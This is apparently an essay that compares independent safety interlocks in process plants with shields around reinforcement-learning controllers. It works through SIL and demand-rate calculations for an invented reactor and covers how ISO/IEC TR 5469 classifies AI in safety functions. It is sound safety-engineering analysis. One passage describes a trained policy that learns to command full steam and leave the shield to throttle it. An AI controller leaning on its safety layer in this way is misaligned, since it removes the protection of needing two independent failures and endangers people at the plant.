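# Independent safety interlocks in industry as a precedent for shields around learned controllers

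## What a safety interlock is and what a shield is

A safety interlock is a mechanism that automatically prevents or stops a dangerous operation when a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock may stop a press when somebody opens the guard, or cut off the heat to a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high. A shield does a similar job for a controller that learned its behaviour through training. It checks the controller's actions against a safety specification as the controller runs, and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Process plants have relied on separate safety systems for many years, and their engineers follow standards that apply from the first hazard study until the equipment is scrapped. Shields for learned controllers date only from about 2017. The older practice is therefore a natural precedent for the newer one, although the two mechanisms are less alike than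 these short definitions suggest.

### A reactor with a controller and a trip

The example from here on is an invented plant. A closed steel vessel holds a liquid mixture that reacts when warm. Steam flows through a jacket around the vessel to heat the mixture, and a pipe brings in fresh feed. More steam speeds up the reaction and yields more product per hour, but too much can raise the pressure enough to burst the vessel.

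A learned policy, meaning a controller whose behaviour comes from training and not from written rules, sets the heating. Every few seconds it reads the temperature, pressure and level and sends a new position to the control valve on the steam line. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. In this plant, the reward rose with output and fell with steam consumption.

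A second set of equipment on the same vessel plays no part in production. It has its own pressure transmitter and a small logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the reading exceeds the limit, the unit cuts power to a second steam valve, and a spring closes it. Engineers call this automatic action a trip. It takes the process to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard cannot develop; here, no steam enters the jacket. The two valves are in series on the same pipe, so the trip works whatever position the policy has commanded for the first valve.

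The vocabulary for such equipment comes from IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009) reproduces the first edition unaltered, and its definitions fit the reactor closely. The pressure transmitter is a sensor, which measures the condition of the process. The unit that compares the reading with the limit is a logic solver, which turns measurements into decisions. The second steam valve is a final element, which carries out the physical action that brings about the safe state. One complete chain, acting against one stated hazard, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). A plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of the sensors, logic solvers and final elements that carry out its SIFs. If the reactor also had a level switch that closed the feed valve before the vessel overfilled, that would be a second SIF in the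 same SIS. The definition of a SIF includes the whole chain because a correct decision by the logic solver is no help if the valve has stuck open.

The equipment that runs the process in normal operation is the control system, or in the industry's phrase the basic process control system (BPCS). In the reactor it consists of the instruments that feed the policy, the computer that runs it, and the steam control valve. The 2003 definition has two halves. A BPCS makes the process operate "in the desired manner", and it performs no SIF for which the plant claims one of the standard's reliability levels. The 2016 edition is blunter: a BPCS performs no SIF at all. (The bare words "control system" are slippery, since the 2003 text lets them cover a BPCS, an SIS or both together. From here on they mean the BPCS.)

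Control and protection also work at different times. The policy adjusts its valve all day, while the trip may go years without acting. Each time the trip has to act is a demand, and a SIF of this kind operates in what the standard calls demand mode. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, if a function in this mode has failed dangerously, a hazard arises only when the process or the BPCS fails as well. For the reactor to burst, the policy (or something else in the plant) has to overheat it while the trip is out of order. Most of the value of the arrangement comes from requiring both failures. In continuous mode, by contrast, a dangerous failure of the safety function leads to a hazard without any further failure. Safety systems that control continuously are rare in process plants, according to the same text, and need individual treatment.

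Machinery interlocks have the same three parts. On a press with a hinged guard, a switch on the hinge is the sensor, a relay is the logic solver, and a contactor is the final element. When the operator opens the guard, the switch changes state, the relay responds, and the contactor cuts power to the ram. The ram stops and cannot start again until the guard is shut. Demands can be more frequent on machinery, because an operator who clears the press by hand may open the guard hundreds of times in a shift, and every opening while the ram is moving is a demand.

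### The standards

Four standards contain most of the rules for this work. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general one, IEC 61508, which covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. The second edition (IEC, 2010) is still in force and also applies in industries that have no standard of their own. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

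IEC 61511 applies the general standard to the process sector, which in the current text (IEC, 2017) includes chemicals, oil and gas, pulp and paper, pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and non-nuclear power generation.

Machine builders have two standards to choose from. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) applies to any technology, including hydraulics and pneumatics, but only to functions that face frequent or continuous demand, and it refers readers to IEC 61508 for other functions. IEC 62061 covers the safety-related control systems of machines, and IEC (2021) extended it to non-electrical technologies. The machinery standards use the term "safety-related parts of control systems", so machine builders describe protection as part of the control system, while process engineers describe control and protection as two systems. The reactor example uses the process industry's vocabulary because it makes the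 comparison with shields clearer.

### What a shield does

Shields come from formal verification, the study of how to prove properties of programs. Researchers in that field had already attached small correcting programs to reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to a learning agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, places shielding among three approaches to making reinforcement learning safer. Designers can shape the reward to favour safe actions, give the agent a second cost to keep down, or use a shield to block unsafe actions as the agent tries to take them.

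The usual alternative to a shield is a penalty in the reward. For the reactor, the designers might deduct a hundred points whenever the pressure passes the limit. The policy then tends to avoid high pressure, but it has to exceed the limit during training to learn from the penalty, and nothing rules out a dangerous valve position afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block. The agent lost points for crashing, but without a shield it was still crashing when the simulation ended. With the shield on, they recorded no crashes. In the 2025 article's first demonstration, a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to keep clear and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it collided many times while learning, and the shielded agent never did.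 Both experiments took place in small simulated worlds, where it is easy to get a model that fits the world.

Designers compute a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The specification defines what must never happen. The model can be much coarser than the real process, as long as it covers everything the process might do that affects safety. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent. It starts with a list of the states that violate the specification and works backwards, adding each state from which the environment can force the system into a listed state whatever the agent does. When a pass adds no new states, the remaining states are safe. The shield permits an action if and only if it is certain to keep the system in a safe state.

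Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method in their 2017 paper with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres a second while the inlet valve is open, and leaves at up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The researchers turned these facts into a game of 602 states and computed a shield in under a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with nothing leaving, would raise the level from 93 to 99. The shield also holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3 litres.

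A plant engineer could build most of that from two level switches and a timer, so for this tank the shield is an interlock. The difference is that its designers used an algorithm to find the number 93, which an engineer would have worked out by hand and written down with the reasoning. The algorithm can still produce a rule for a more complicated specification, but that rule may be far too intricate for anyone to check by hand.

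For the reactor, the specification would require the pressure to stay below the limit. The model would give the fastest pressure rise that could follow from each valve position, and would have to account for heat stored in the jacket, which keeps warming the vessel after the steam stops. A shield computed from the specification and the model would stop the valve from opening further while the pressure was still some way below the limit.

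*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines a probabilistic shield for environments where safety cannot be guaranteed. It allows an action if the agent could still, by acting as safely as possible from then on, keep the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps below a threshold. In the demonstration, gusts had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course, and the shield used a 20-step horizon with thresholds of 0, 3 and 5%. Stricter thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the agents allowed a little risk learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the one allowed no risk. Process engineers also work with tolerable probabilities, but they mostly quantify the chance that the protection itself fails, rather than the chance that a permitted action turns out badly.

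### Before the choice or after it

Designers can put a shield in either of two places. In pre-shielding ("preemptive" in the 2017 paper), the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before the policy chooses one. For the reactor, the list at a given moment might contain every valve position up to 40% open. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list.

In post-shielding (called "post-posed" shielding in 2017), the policy can choose any action, and the shield checks that choice. If the policy commands a valve position of 70% but only positions up to 40% are safe, the shield sends 40% to the valve instead. The policy doesn't have to be changed, so a shield can be added after training is finished. Post-shielding is also the type closer to a plant interlock, which likewise works without changes to the controller.

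When a post-shield replaces a command during training, the designers must decide what reward the policy receives for the original command. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The designers can punish the original command, which discourages it but does not guarantee that it disappears from the finished policy. Or they can give it the reward that the replacement earned, in which case unsafe commands may well become part of the best policy the agent can find, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. The finished policy may issue unsafe commands under either option, so the shield has to stay on after training.

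The second answer would look odd in a chemical plant. The reactor's policy could learn to command full steam at all times and leave the shield to throttle it. Production would run well, but the shield would be regulating the heat, and its failure alone would overheat the reactor. This is continuous mode in the sense of IEC 61511, and it removes the protection that comes from needing two failures at once.

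### How far the likeness goes

The 2017 paper describes "a clear boundary between the learning agent and the shield", with safety and correctness on one side and convergence and optimality on the other. The 2025 article keeps that division by making the specification independent of what the agent is learning to achieve. A process engineer would find the principle familiar, but the boundary in the reactor separates two sets of hardware so that a fault in one leaves the other working. The boundary in the shielding papers divides a design into two parts that researchers can reason about separately, which helps them prove that the agent still learns properly with the shield in place.

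A shield, as these papers describe it, corresponds only to the interlock's logic solver. It takes the state of the process as given and sends its approved command through the same actuator the policy uses. The reactor's trip has its own transmitter and valve. It responds to the pressure, whatever its cause, and does not use the policy's command. If the steam valve jammed open, the shield would be ineffective, but the trip would still work.

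They also intervene differently. Shield designers aim to interfere as little as possible, so a well-made shield adjusts a command and lets production continue, whereas a trip shuts off the steam and the batch may be lost. Shields also need a fallback similar to a trip, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls for one, such as braking or landing, in case the system reaches a state from which the shield can no longer guarantee safety.

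Industry has long kept protection separate from control, and it has worked out in detail what that takes. What would the same practice require of a shield around a learned policy? If a shield met those requirements, how far would the industrial precedent justify relying on it?

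## Setting how reliable the safety layer must be

Before engineers design a trip, they decide how reliable it has to be. A common method in process plants is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). For one hazardous event, the team estimates how often its causes occur and multiplies that by the chance that each protection layer fails to stop it. A protection layer is any independent means of lowering the risk, such as a relief valve or a trip. If the resulting frequency is higher than the company will tolerate, a safety instrumented function has to provide the remaining risk reduction.

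### From a hazard to a target

IEC 61511 starts with a hazard and risk assessment. Under the 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the team describes each hazardous event, its causes, its consequences and its likelihood, and records its assumptions, including expected demand rates. The assessment covers start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, which matters for a learned policy trained mostly on steady operation.

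For the reactor, the hazardous event is a burst vessel. Suppose the team finds two causes. The control system, including the policy, overheats the vessel about once in ten years. Feed that is too concentrated also arrives about once in ten years, and the mixture then reacts faster than planned. Together they place 0.2 demands a year on the safety layer.

The team then accounts for the other protection layers. The reactor has a spring-loaded relief valve that opens somewhat above the trip's pressure limit, and the team assumes that it fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The team can include the valve in the calculation only if it is independent of the trip and of the causes. For example, the calculation would be wrong if a deposit could plug both the relief valve and the trip's pressure connection. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500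 years.

The company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, a limit that IEC 61511 does not set. Ed Marszal, head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the ISA 84 standards committee since 1994, says in the firm's podcast that some countries set numerical limits on fatal accidents affecting people outside the plant. The United States leaves the judgement to the operating company.

The rest is division:

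required PFD = 0.00001 / (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.005

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that a safety function will fail when needed. The reactor's trip may fail on at most one demand in 200.

### The two SIL tables

The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. There are two tables, one in terms of PFD and one in terms of dangerous failures per hour. The limits are the same in the 2003 edition and in the current one, which Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) summarise in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*. Here the two tables are side by side:

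| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD. The reactor's trip needs a factor of 200, which puts it in SIL 2. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so the specification should give the required risk reduction factor as well as the level. A trip with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2, but it would let the vessel burst almost twice as often as the company tolerates.

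The two scales agree at roughly one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in ten lets through 0.1 events a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is close to the upper limit of SIL 1 in the last column. At much higher demand rates the scales diverge, so the choice of table matters a great deal.

### Where a PFD comes from

A trip valve that has stuck open looks like a working one during normal running, because both are open. Nobody finds the fault until the valve has to close or a technician tests it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. In the simplest model, such failures occur at a constant rate, λ, and a proof test every T hours finds any fault and restores the equipment to as-new condition.

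At a time t after the last test, the chance that the trip has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt). While λt is small, this is very nearly λt. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can arrive at any point on that line, so the average is half the final value:

PFD ≈ λT / 2

Lundteigen and colleagues work through a trip with one pressure transmitter, one logic solver and one valve, like the reactor's. They use hypothetical failure rates, close to handbook values, of 1 per million hours for the transmitter, 0.1 for the logic solver and 3 for the valve. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of the total of 4.1 per million hours. With a test once a year (8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.018, which is only SIL 1. To reach 0.005, the plant has to test every 2,439 hours, or about every 100 days.

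The formula covers parts that wear out or break at random, but not design mistakes, such as a limit set too high, which the standards call systematic failures. The 2003 text states that nobody can predict the rate of these failures statistically. The omission is tolerable for the reactor's trip because its logic is one comparison with one number. A shield's logic comes from a model of the process, and an error in that model has no λ and is just as serious after a test as before it. The formula therefore gives a PFD for the computer that runs the shield but does not account for errors in the shield's logic.

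### Limits on the control system

The analysis so far has assumed that the control system overheats the vessel once in ten years. IEC 61511 restricts how low a rate the team may assume, even with a very good controller. The limits below apply to control systems that do not themselves conform to the standard, which is nearly all of them.

A team may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. The 2016 edition keeps the limit from the 2003 edition, but its wording now refers to the average frequency of dangerous failures of a control system "as an initiating source". IEC (2026) still lists the 2016 edition, with its 2017 amendment, as the current text.

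Marszal says that somebody complains about this figure in nearly every LOPA meeting, and concedes that they have a point, because a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year at that rate, which is more than plants see. He still defends the rule for two reasons. First, 10⁻⁵ an hour is the upper limit of SIL 1 in the frequency table, so anyone who claims a better rate is claiming a SIL 1 safety function and ought to design, test and maintain it as one. Second, people can change an ordinary control loop, or switch it to manual, without the formal review that a change to a safety system needs, and equipment failure rates don't include the errors that result.

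The standard also limits how much risk reduction a team may credit to a control system that acts as a protection layer. Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. If the flow drops, the control system can turn the burner down to a minimum flame before the safety system has to shut it off. This makes the furnace safer, so the team may credit it. The 2003 edition required the credited risk reduction factor to be below 10, while the 2016 edition also allows exactly 10. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes this change as bringing the text into line with common practice.

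The larger change in 2016 was a limit on the number of such layers. The team may credit one control-system layer against an event that the control system caused, and two against any other event. In the furnace example, if a pump fails, the team may credit both the minimum flame and an alarm that the control system raises for the operator, but if a control loop fails, it may credit only one of them. The layers must also be separate enough from the cause, and from each other, to count. A hot backup controller does not count as independent, since it shares parts and firmware with the primary. Marszal's fault-tree calculations support a limit of about two, because layers that share only the central processor can reach a combined factor of 100, but not 1,000.

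A shield that runs on the reactor's control computer, beside the policy, counts as a control-system layer, so it can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. That uses up all the credit the control system is allowed for events that the policy causes, so an operator alarm on the same system would get none. Even the factor of 10 is doubtful if the shield shares the policy's transmitter and valve.

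If the team credits the shield with the full factor of ten anyway, demands on the trip from the control system fall from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. Concentrated feed still causes 0.1 demands a year, because the shield's model assumes normal feed. The total therefore falls only from 0.2 to 0.11 a year, and the trip's required probability of failure on demand relaxes from 0.005 to 0.009, which is still in the SIL 2 range.

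### Whether test results could earn the policy more

These rules predate learned policies, but they apply to a learned policy because it runs the process. They limit how reliable a team may assume a controller to be, but don't guarantee that a particular controller is that reliable. Marszal considers 0.1 failures a year very conservative for ordinary loops, based on failure statistics for their hardware. The reactor's policy has no comparable record, and it can overheat the vessel even when all the hardware works, by choosing a bad valve position in conditions that were rare in its training. For a new policy, 0.1 failures a year may well be optimistic.

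If the policy runs for several years with few demands on the trip, the team has grounds to use 0.1 instead of a worse figure. Justifying a figure below 0.1 is much harder, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ an hour takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or 34 years on one reactor. A company with 34 identical reactors could collect those hours in a year, and a simulator could produce them in an afternoon.

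Hours of operation are weaker evidence for a learned policy than for a valve. A valve fails at random, so hours on one valve are evidence about the next. A fixed policy typically chooses the same command whenever it receives the same inputs, so its dangerous failures depend on which situations occur. Thirty-four years of normal feed provide very little evidence about concentrated feed. Simulated hours are also limited to the situations that the simulator's developers put in. I therefore wouldn't expect any number of hours alone to persuade an assessor.

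The standards do allow credit for a track record, known as prior use. Derbyshire quotes the 2016 clause, which requires the plant to identify the device by revision number, keep it under change control, and justify the old evidence again after every change. A retrained policy is a new revision, and a policy that keeps learning in service changes too often to build up a record. These rules may change, since the draft third edition of IEC 61508's Part 7 revises its annex on such evidence, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

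A team that wants to claim a failure rate below the floor has to treat the policy as a safety function and meet the whole standard, which requires more than test results. Claiming the lower rate would also bring little benefit. If the team could assume one control system failure every 100 years instead of every ten, total demands would fall to 0.11 a year, the same as with the shield, and the trip would still have to be SIL 2.

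### When the policy makes 20 demands a year

Now suppose the company retrains the policy for higher output. The new policy runs closer to the pressure limit, and the trip has to act 20 times a year, or about every 18 days. Nothing else changes. The same division as before gives:

required PFD = 0.00001 / (20 × 0.01) = 0.00005

A failure probability of 0.00005 is one failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. Under a corrigendum from IEC (2016), designers should reconsider the process whenever they need a risk reduction factor above 10,000. Lundteigen and colleagues reach the same 0.00005 in a case study of a gas flare, with the same demand rate, backup and tolerable frequency. Their trip would need a proof test every 24 hours, which they call unrealistic and say would probably wear the equipment out.

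The number is wrong because the formula counts the same failure more than once. Suppose the plant tests the trip once a year, and the trip fails halfway between two tests. At 0.2 demands a year, the remaining six months bring 0.1 demands on average, so there is about a one in ten chance that a demand occurs while the trip is out of action. At 20 demands a year, the same six months bring ten demands, and the formula counts ten dangerous events. But on the first demand, the pressure passes the trip's limit, and either the relief valve lifts or the vessel bursts. Either way, the operators learn that the trip has failed and repair it before they heat another batch, so the failure leads to only one dangerous event.

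A slightly longer calculation covers both cases. Let D be the demand rate, and count only the first demand after each failure. The rate at which demands get past the trip is then:

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

When demands are rare compared with tests, the hazardous event rate is close to λDT/2, the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. When demands are frequent, it approaches λ. With annual tests and 0.2 demands a year, the exact result is 0.094λ and the low-demand formula gives 0.1λ. With 20 demands a year, the exact result is 0.95λ, but the low-demand formula gives 10λ.

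For the busy reactor, the designer has to control λ itself. The relief valve stops 99 of every 100 events that get past the trip, so the trip may fail dangerously 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour (0.001 / 8,760). This is SIL 2 again in the frequency table, just short of SIL 3.

The current standard defines low demand mode as no more than one demand a year and high demand mode as more than one. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the standard permits either measure in high demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them. The IEC corrigendum does include a note that the continuous-mode criteria will normally be appropriate in high demand mode. The once-a-year threshold is a rough guide, because the calculation above depends on D multiplied by T. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also compared demands with proof tests, and Kenexis argues that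 test frequency should decide the mode instead of a once-a-year threshold.

The frequency target is more lenient than SIL 4, but the reactor's trip does not meet it. Its parts fail 4.1 times per million hours, 36 times the permitted rate. More frequent tests hardly help, because demands come every 18 days and one usually occurs before a test can reveal the fault. The plant needs better or duplicate equipment, and the standard requires duplication in any case. A SIL 2 function may rely on single devices in low demand mode, but in high demand or continuous mode it must still work after any one device has failed. A policy that relies on its trip this often therefore requires at least a second transmitter and a second trip valve.

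### Why a shield belongs in the second mode

Twenty demands a year is a lot for a process trip and very few for a shield. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm in simulation to reach for targets near a moving person. At every step, their shield checked that the arm could still stop safely, and a failsafe controller took over if it could not. The trained policy triggered the failsafe in 2.5% of its steps. By replacing risky actions earlier, the researchers cut this to about 0.25%. (The replacements are corrections too, so the shield as a whole was not necessarily less busy.)

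The robot arm percentages won't carry over directly to a reactor, but they give a sense of scale. If the reactor's policy sends a command every five seconds, it sends 6.3 million a year. If 0.25% of them needed correction, the shield would step in about 43 times a day. For the shield to step in at most once a year, fewer than one in 6 million commands could need correction.

Not every intervention is a demand in the strict sense, because a shield blocks any command it cannot show to be safe, and many of those commands would have done no harm. Even if only one in 1,000 blocked commands would have burst the vessel, an intervention rate of 0.25% would still mean about 16 demands a year. A shield's demand rate is therefore closer to that of the guard switch on a press than to that of the reactor's trip.

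The frequency target is useful here because it doesn't depend on the demand rate. Nobody knows in advance how often a new policy will need correction, and the rate may change each time the company retrains the policy. If the shield is the only layer before the relief valve, its target is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour whether it acts twice a month or 40 times a day.

The argument that one failure leads to one event holds for hardware, which works correctly until it breaks. But a shield with an error in its model is wrong in certain situations from the first day, and each extra demand is another chance to encounter one. If the shield misjudges one demand in 10,000, then at 20 demands a year it lets through 0.002 dangerous events a year, twice the permitted rate. At one demand a day it lets through 0.037 a year, and to meet the target it could misjudge no more than one demand in 365,000.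 A proof test would not lower the shield's error rate, because it looks for parts that have broken since the last test.

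## Deciding whether a learned component may sit inside the safety layer

Engineers can compute a shield from a model, or they can train a neural network to act as one. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set in training, so it may be impossible to say what rule the shield follows. Designers therefore have to decide how close to the protection a learned component may come. In the reactor, it could run the process, as the policy does. It could influence how often the trip has to act, for example by warning operators that the pressure is about to rise. Or it could be part of the protection and decide when to close the steam valve.

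### Usage levels and technology classes

The main international guidance on this choice is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it without changes. It offers a way to classify AI by its position in the system and by how well engineers can check it. The positions are called usage levels. The examples in this table apply them to the reactor:

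| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | A network that closes the trip valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without deciding automatically | A network that looks for faults in the trip's transmitter |
| B1 | In development only, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A program that writes the trip's logic |
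| B2 | In development only, where it cannot | A program that suggests tests for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A program that forecasts the plant's steam bill |

The other half of the scheme consists of three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards, such as IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. For class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

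The class depends on the particular model. According to TR 5469, a simple linear formula belongs in class I if an engineer chose its coefficients by hand. A linear formula learned from data can also be class I if engineers have analysed and verified it. A deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries that run it can be class I.

A class I component can be used at any level under the existing standards. A class II component at levels A1 to C must meet additional requirements, and a class III component at those levels has no way to comply. At level D, the class doesn't matter, and only there does the scheme allow a component to keep learning in service. A company with a large neural network therefore has a strong reason to argue that it belongs at level D.

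### Four learned components

The reactor's policy is outside the trip, but it affects how often the pressure reaches the trip's limit. TR 5469 gives a change in this demand rate as its example of level C, so the policy belongs at that level. If the policy is a large neural network, it is probably class III, unless the team can find enough extra checks to justify class II.

Suppose the plant adds a learned alarm predictor, which reads the reactor's instruments and warns the operator ten minutes before the pressure is likely to reach the limit. If the hazard analysis takes no credit for the warning, the predictor is also at level C, which includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the team credits the alarm with reducing the risk tenfold, its failure becomes critical and level C no longer fits. The closest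 match is then A2, because the predictor supplies information and the operator makes the decision.

A neural network that detects people in camera images of a robot's working area, so that the robot can stop when someone comes too close, is at A1. The rest of the safety function cannot act without the network's output. Such a network is class II at best.

The level of a neural network used as a shield depends on whether the plant relies on it. Suppose the reactor's team credits the shield with a factor of ten and relaxes the trip's required PFD from 0.005 to 0.009, as before. If the shield does not work, the vessel bursts 0.2 × 0.009 × 0.01 = 0.000018 times a year, nearly twice the rate the company tolerates. The shield is therefore part of the protection, and because it acts automatically, it is at level A1. If the team gave it no credit and kept the trip at 0.005, the same network would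 be at level C.

A shield computed from a specification and a model is easier to classify, because its designers can check the algorithm and the result separately. It may well qualify as class I. A network trained to imitate that shield could also qualify if someone verified it after training. For the hot-water tank described earlier, verification would mean comparing the network with the computed shield in all 602 states.

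### Why segregation alone does not give level D

Level D requires sufficient segregation and behaviour control. Segregation keeps the AI from disabling or altering the safety function. TR 5469 gives the example of a sandbox or hypervisor, software that confines a program to its own part of a computer. In the reactor, the trip's separate transmitter, logic solver and valve provide this segregation in hardware. If the policy and the trip shared a computer without such a barrier, one software fault could both overheat the vessel and block the trip.

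Behaviour control has to cover what the AI does to the process, because a perfectly segregated policy can still make the trip's job harder. Suppose a retrained policy overheats the vessel 0.4 times a year instead of 0.1. Every part of the trip is still separate, but total demands rise from 0.2 to 0.5 a year:

required PFD = 0.00001 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.002

With the same equipment, the plant now has to test the trip every 41 days instead of every 100. If nobody notices that demands have become more frequent and the old schedule continues, the vessel bursts once in 40,000 years instead of once in 100,000. The change would be hard to notice because the plant would expect 2.5 demands over five years instead of one, and chance could easily produce that difference.

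An ordinary control loop can raise the demand rate too. IEC 61511 allows this if the hazard analysis assumes a realistic rate, so a plant could satisfy that standard with a class III policy even though TR 5469 provides no route for such a policy. The two documents don't strictly conflict, since TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements. The plant must still justify the demand rate it assumes, and retraining may change the controller's behaviour.

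Engineers could bring the policy closer to level D by limiting the steam, for example with a pipe restriction narrow enough that even a fully open control valve could not burst the vessel with normal feed. This would remove most of the policy's influence on the demand rate but reduce output somewhat. They could also design the trip to meet the frequency target from the start, with the duplicate equipment this requires.

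### A hydrogen forecaster beside an emergency shutdown

A recent system for hydrogen-fuelled ships shows how hard it can be to tell level C from level D. Compressed hydrogen leaks easily and burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. As soon as the concentration reaches 4% during fuelling, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Because shutdowns are costly and disruptive, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a forecaster designed to warn operators in time to prevent them. A conventional logic solver runs the shutdown, whatever the forecaster predicts.

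Once any of 29 sensors detects hydrogen, the forecaster's group of small neural networks takes ten seconds to estimate how fast the gas is leaking. A second model, a Gaussian process, then predicts how the concentration will develop throughout the space and gives a margin of uncertainty for each prediction. The researchers had no data from a ship, so they trained and tested the models on 22 real and ten simulated releases in a channel 5.8 metres long.

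The predicted concentration was wrong by about 1.8 percentage points on average, nearly half of the 4% at which the shutdown acts. Flehmig and colleagues compare the error with the sensors' accuracy of one point, which makes the forecast look good. An error of that size may be tolerable in an early warning, but a shutdown that relied on the forecast could act much too late. The forecaster also keeps its estimate of the leak rate fixed after the first ten seconds, so it would probably underestimate a leak that grew later.

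The researchers put the forecaster at level D because the shutdown is independent of it. They added a check on incoming data and a monitor for conditions unlike those in training, and a fault in either might cause unnecessary action but would not stop the shutdown from working. (The forecaster and the shutdown do use the same sensor readings, so a bad sensor could mislead both.)

Their case for segregation is good, but level C seems to fit better. The forecaster is meant to reduce the number of shutdowns, which changes the demand rate. It could also raise that rate if operators trusted a forecast that was too low and carried on fuelling. An operator who wanted to defend level D could set the shutdown's required reliability as if the forecaster did not exist, but would then need evidence that the forecaster never makes demands more frequent.

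### What the standards allow

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. Clause 11.5.5.6 in the 2003 text of IEC 61511 is one such ban. It applies when a plant wants to use a general-purpose industrial controller, configured for safety work, as the logic solver in a SIL 2 function. The plant must show, among other things, that the controller does not use artificial intelligence.

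The ban applies only to logic solvers, so its wording would not exclude the camera network, which serves as a sensor. It also does not cover purpose-built safety controllers, whose makers follow IEC 61508. A learned component outside the ban must still meet the standard's other requirements, which is harder than avoiding the ban. Plants that work to the 2016 edition should use that edition's wording of the clause.

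The third edition of IEC 61508 will handle AI through the technology classes. The voting draft of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), covers class I software in the ordinary way. It covers class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still in preparation. It does not list class III software. However, a note allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class. A computer could therefore have a SIL 2 rating even if the class III network running on it had none.

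IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, which contains the software requirements, is less clear. It lists classes II and III together as software to which the standard applies, without the condition in Part 1. Notes in BSI's copy of the scope refer readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details. If the draft wording survives, a class III network would be within the scope of Part 3, although TR 5469 found no adequate methods for it.

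Neither the new edition nor TS 22440 was ready for use in late 2026. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and IEC's entry for Part 3 gives the same date.

TS 22440 appears to be further behind. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page, describes a first part with requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI as a development tool. The requirements for conventional safety functions would cover a shield built without machine learning. Another part will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development. If IEC 61508 comes out first, it will cover class II components, but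 the extra requirements they have to meet will not yet be published.

### What EU law requires of machinery

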